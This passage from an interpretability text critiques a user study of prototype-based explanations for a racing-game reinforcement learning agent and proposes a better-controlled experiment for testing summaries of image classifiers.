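*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) reports the closest such test of selected prototypes. Its model drives a car in a simple racing game and chooses actions by comparing the current situation with one prototype for each kind of action, such as accelerating. Each prototype is a real moment from earlier drives. One group of 25 people saw these prototypes. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations.

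The car drove safely in ten situations on the ordinary track, and the groups gave these similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which had new kinds of road and red obstacles. People who had seen the prototypes gave these ten situations lower safety ratings than the other participants, who tended to overestimate the car's safety.

This is encouraging, because people had to predict the model's behaviour and the model did use the prototypes. But the paper shows the results only as charts, without a statistical test. All the failures happened on tracks that looked unusual, so someone who rated every unfamiliar track as unsafe would have been right each time without knowing anything else about the car. The prototypes came from the ordinary track and may have helped mainly by showing people what it looked like. The text given to the other group may also have contributed to the difference,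 since reading about millions of simulations could make people more confident in the car.

Vamshi and Yang could have separated these explanations by including strange tracks that the car handled well and ordinary-looking ones on which it failed. A similar test would work for summaries of classifiers. One group would see a summary of the ear classifier and another a summary of the lawn classifier. Both would then predict their classifier's labels for the same new pictures, including spaniels on carpets and setters on lawns. If the two groups gave the same answers, they would have learned nothing from the summaries about how the classifiers differ, even if they sorted the dogs well. Adding a third group that sees random images from each learned class would test whether the selection matters.

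Such an experiment would need to limit feedback. If participants saw the classifier's answer after each practice picture, they could work out the role of lawns from the answers alone, and researchers would wrongly attribute that learning to the summary.
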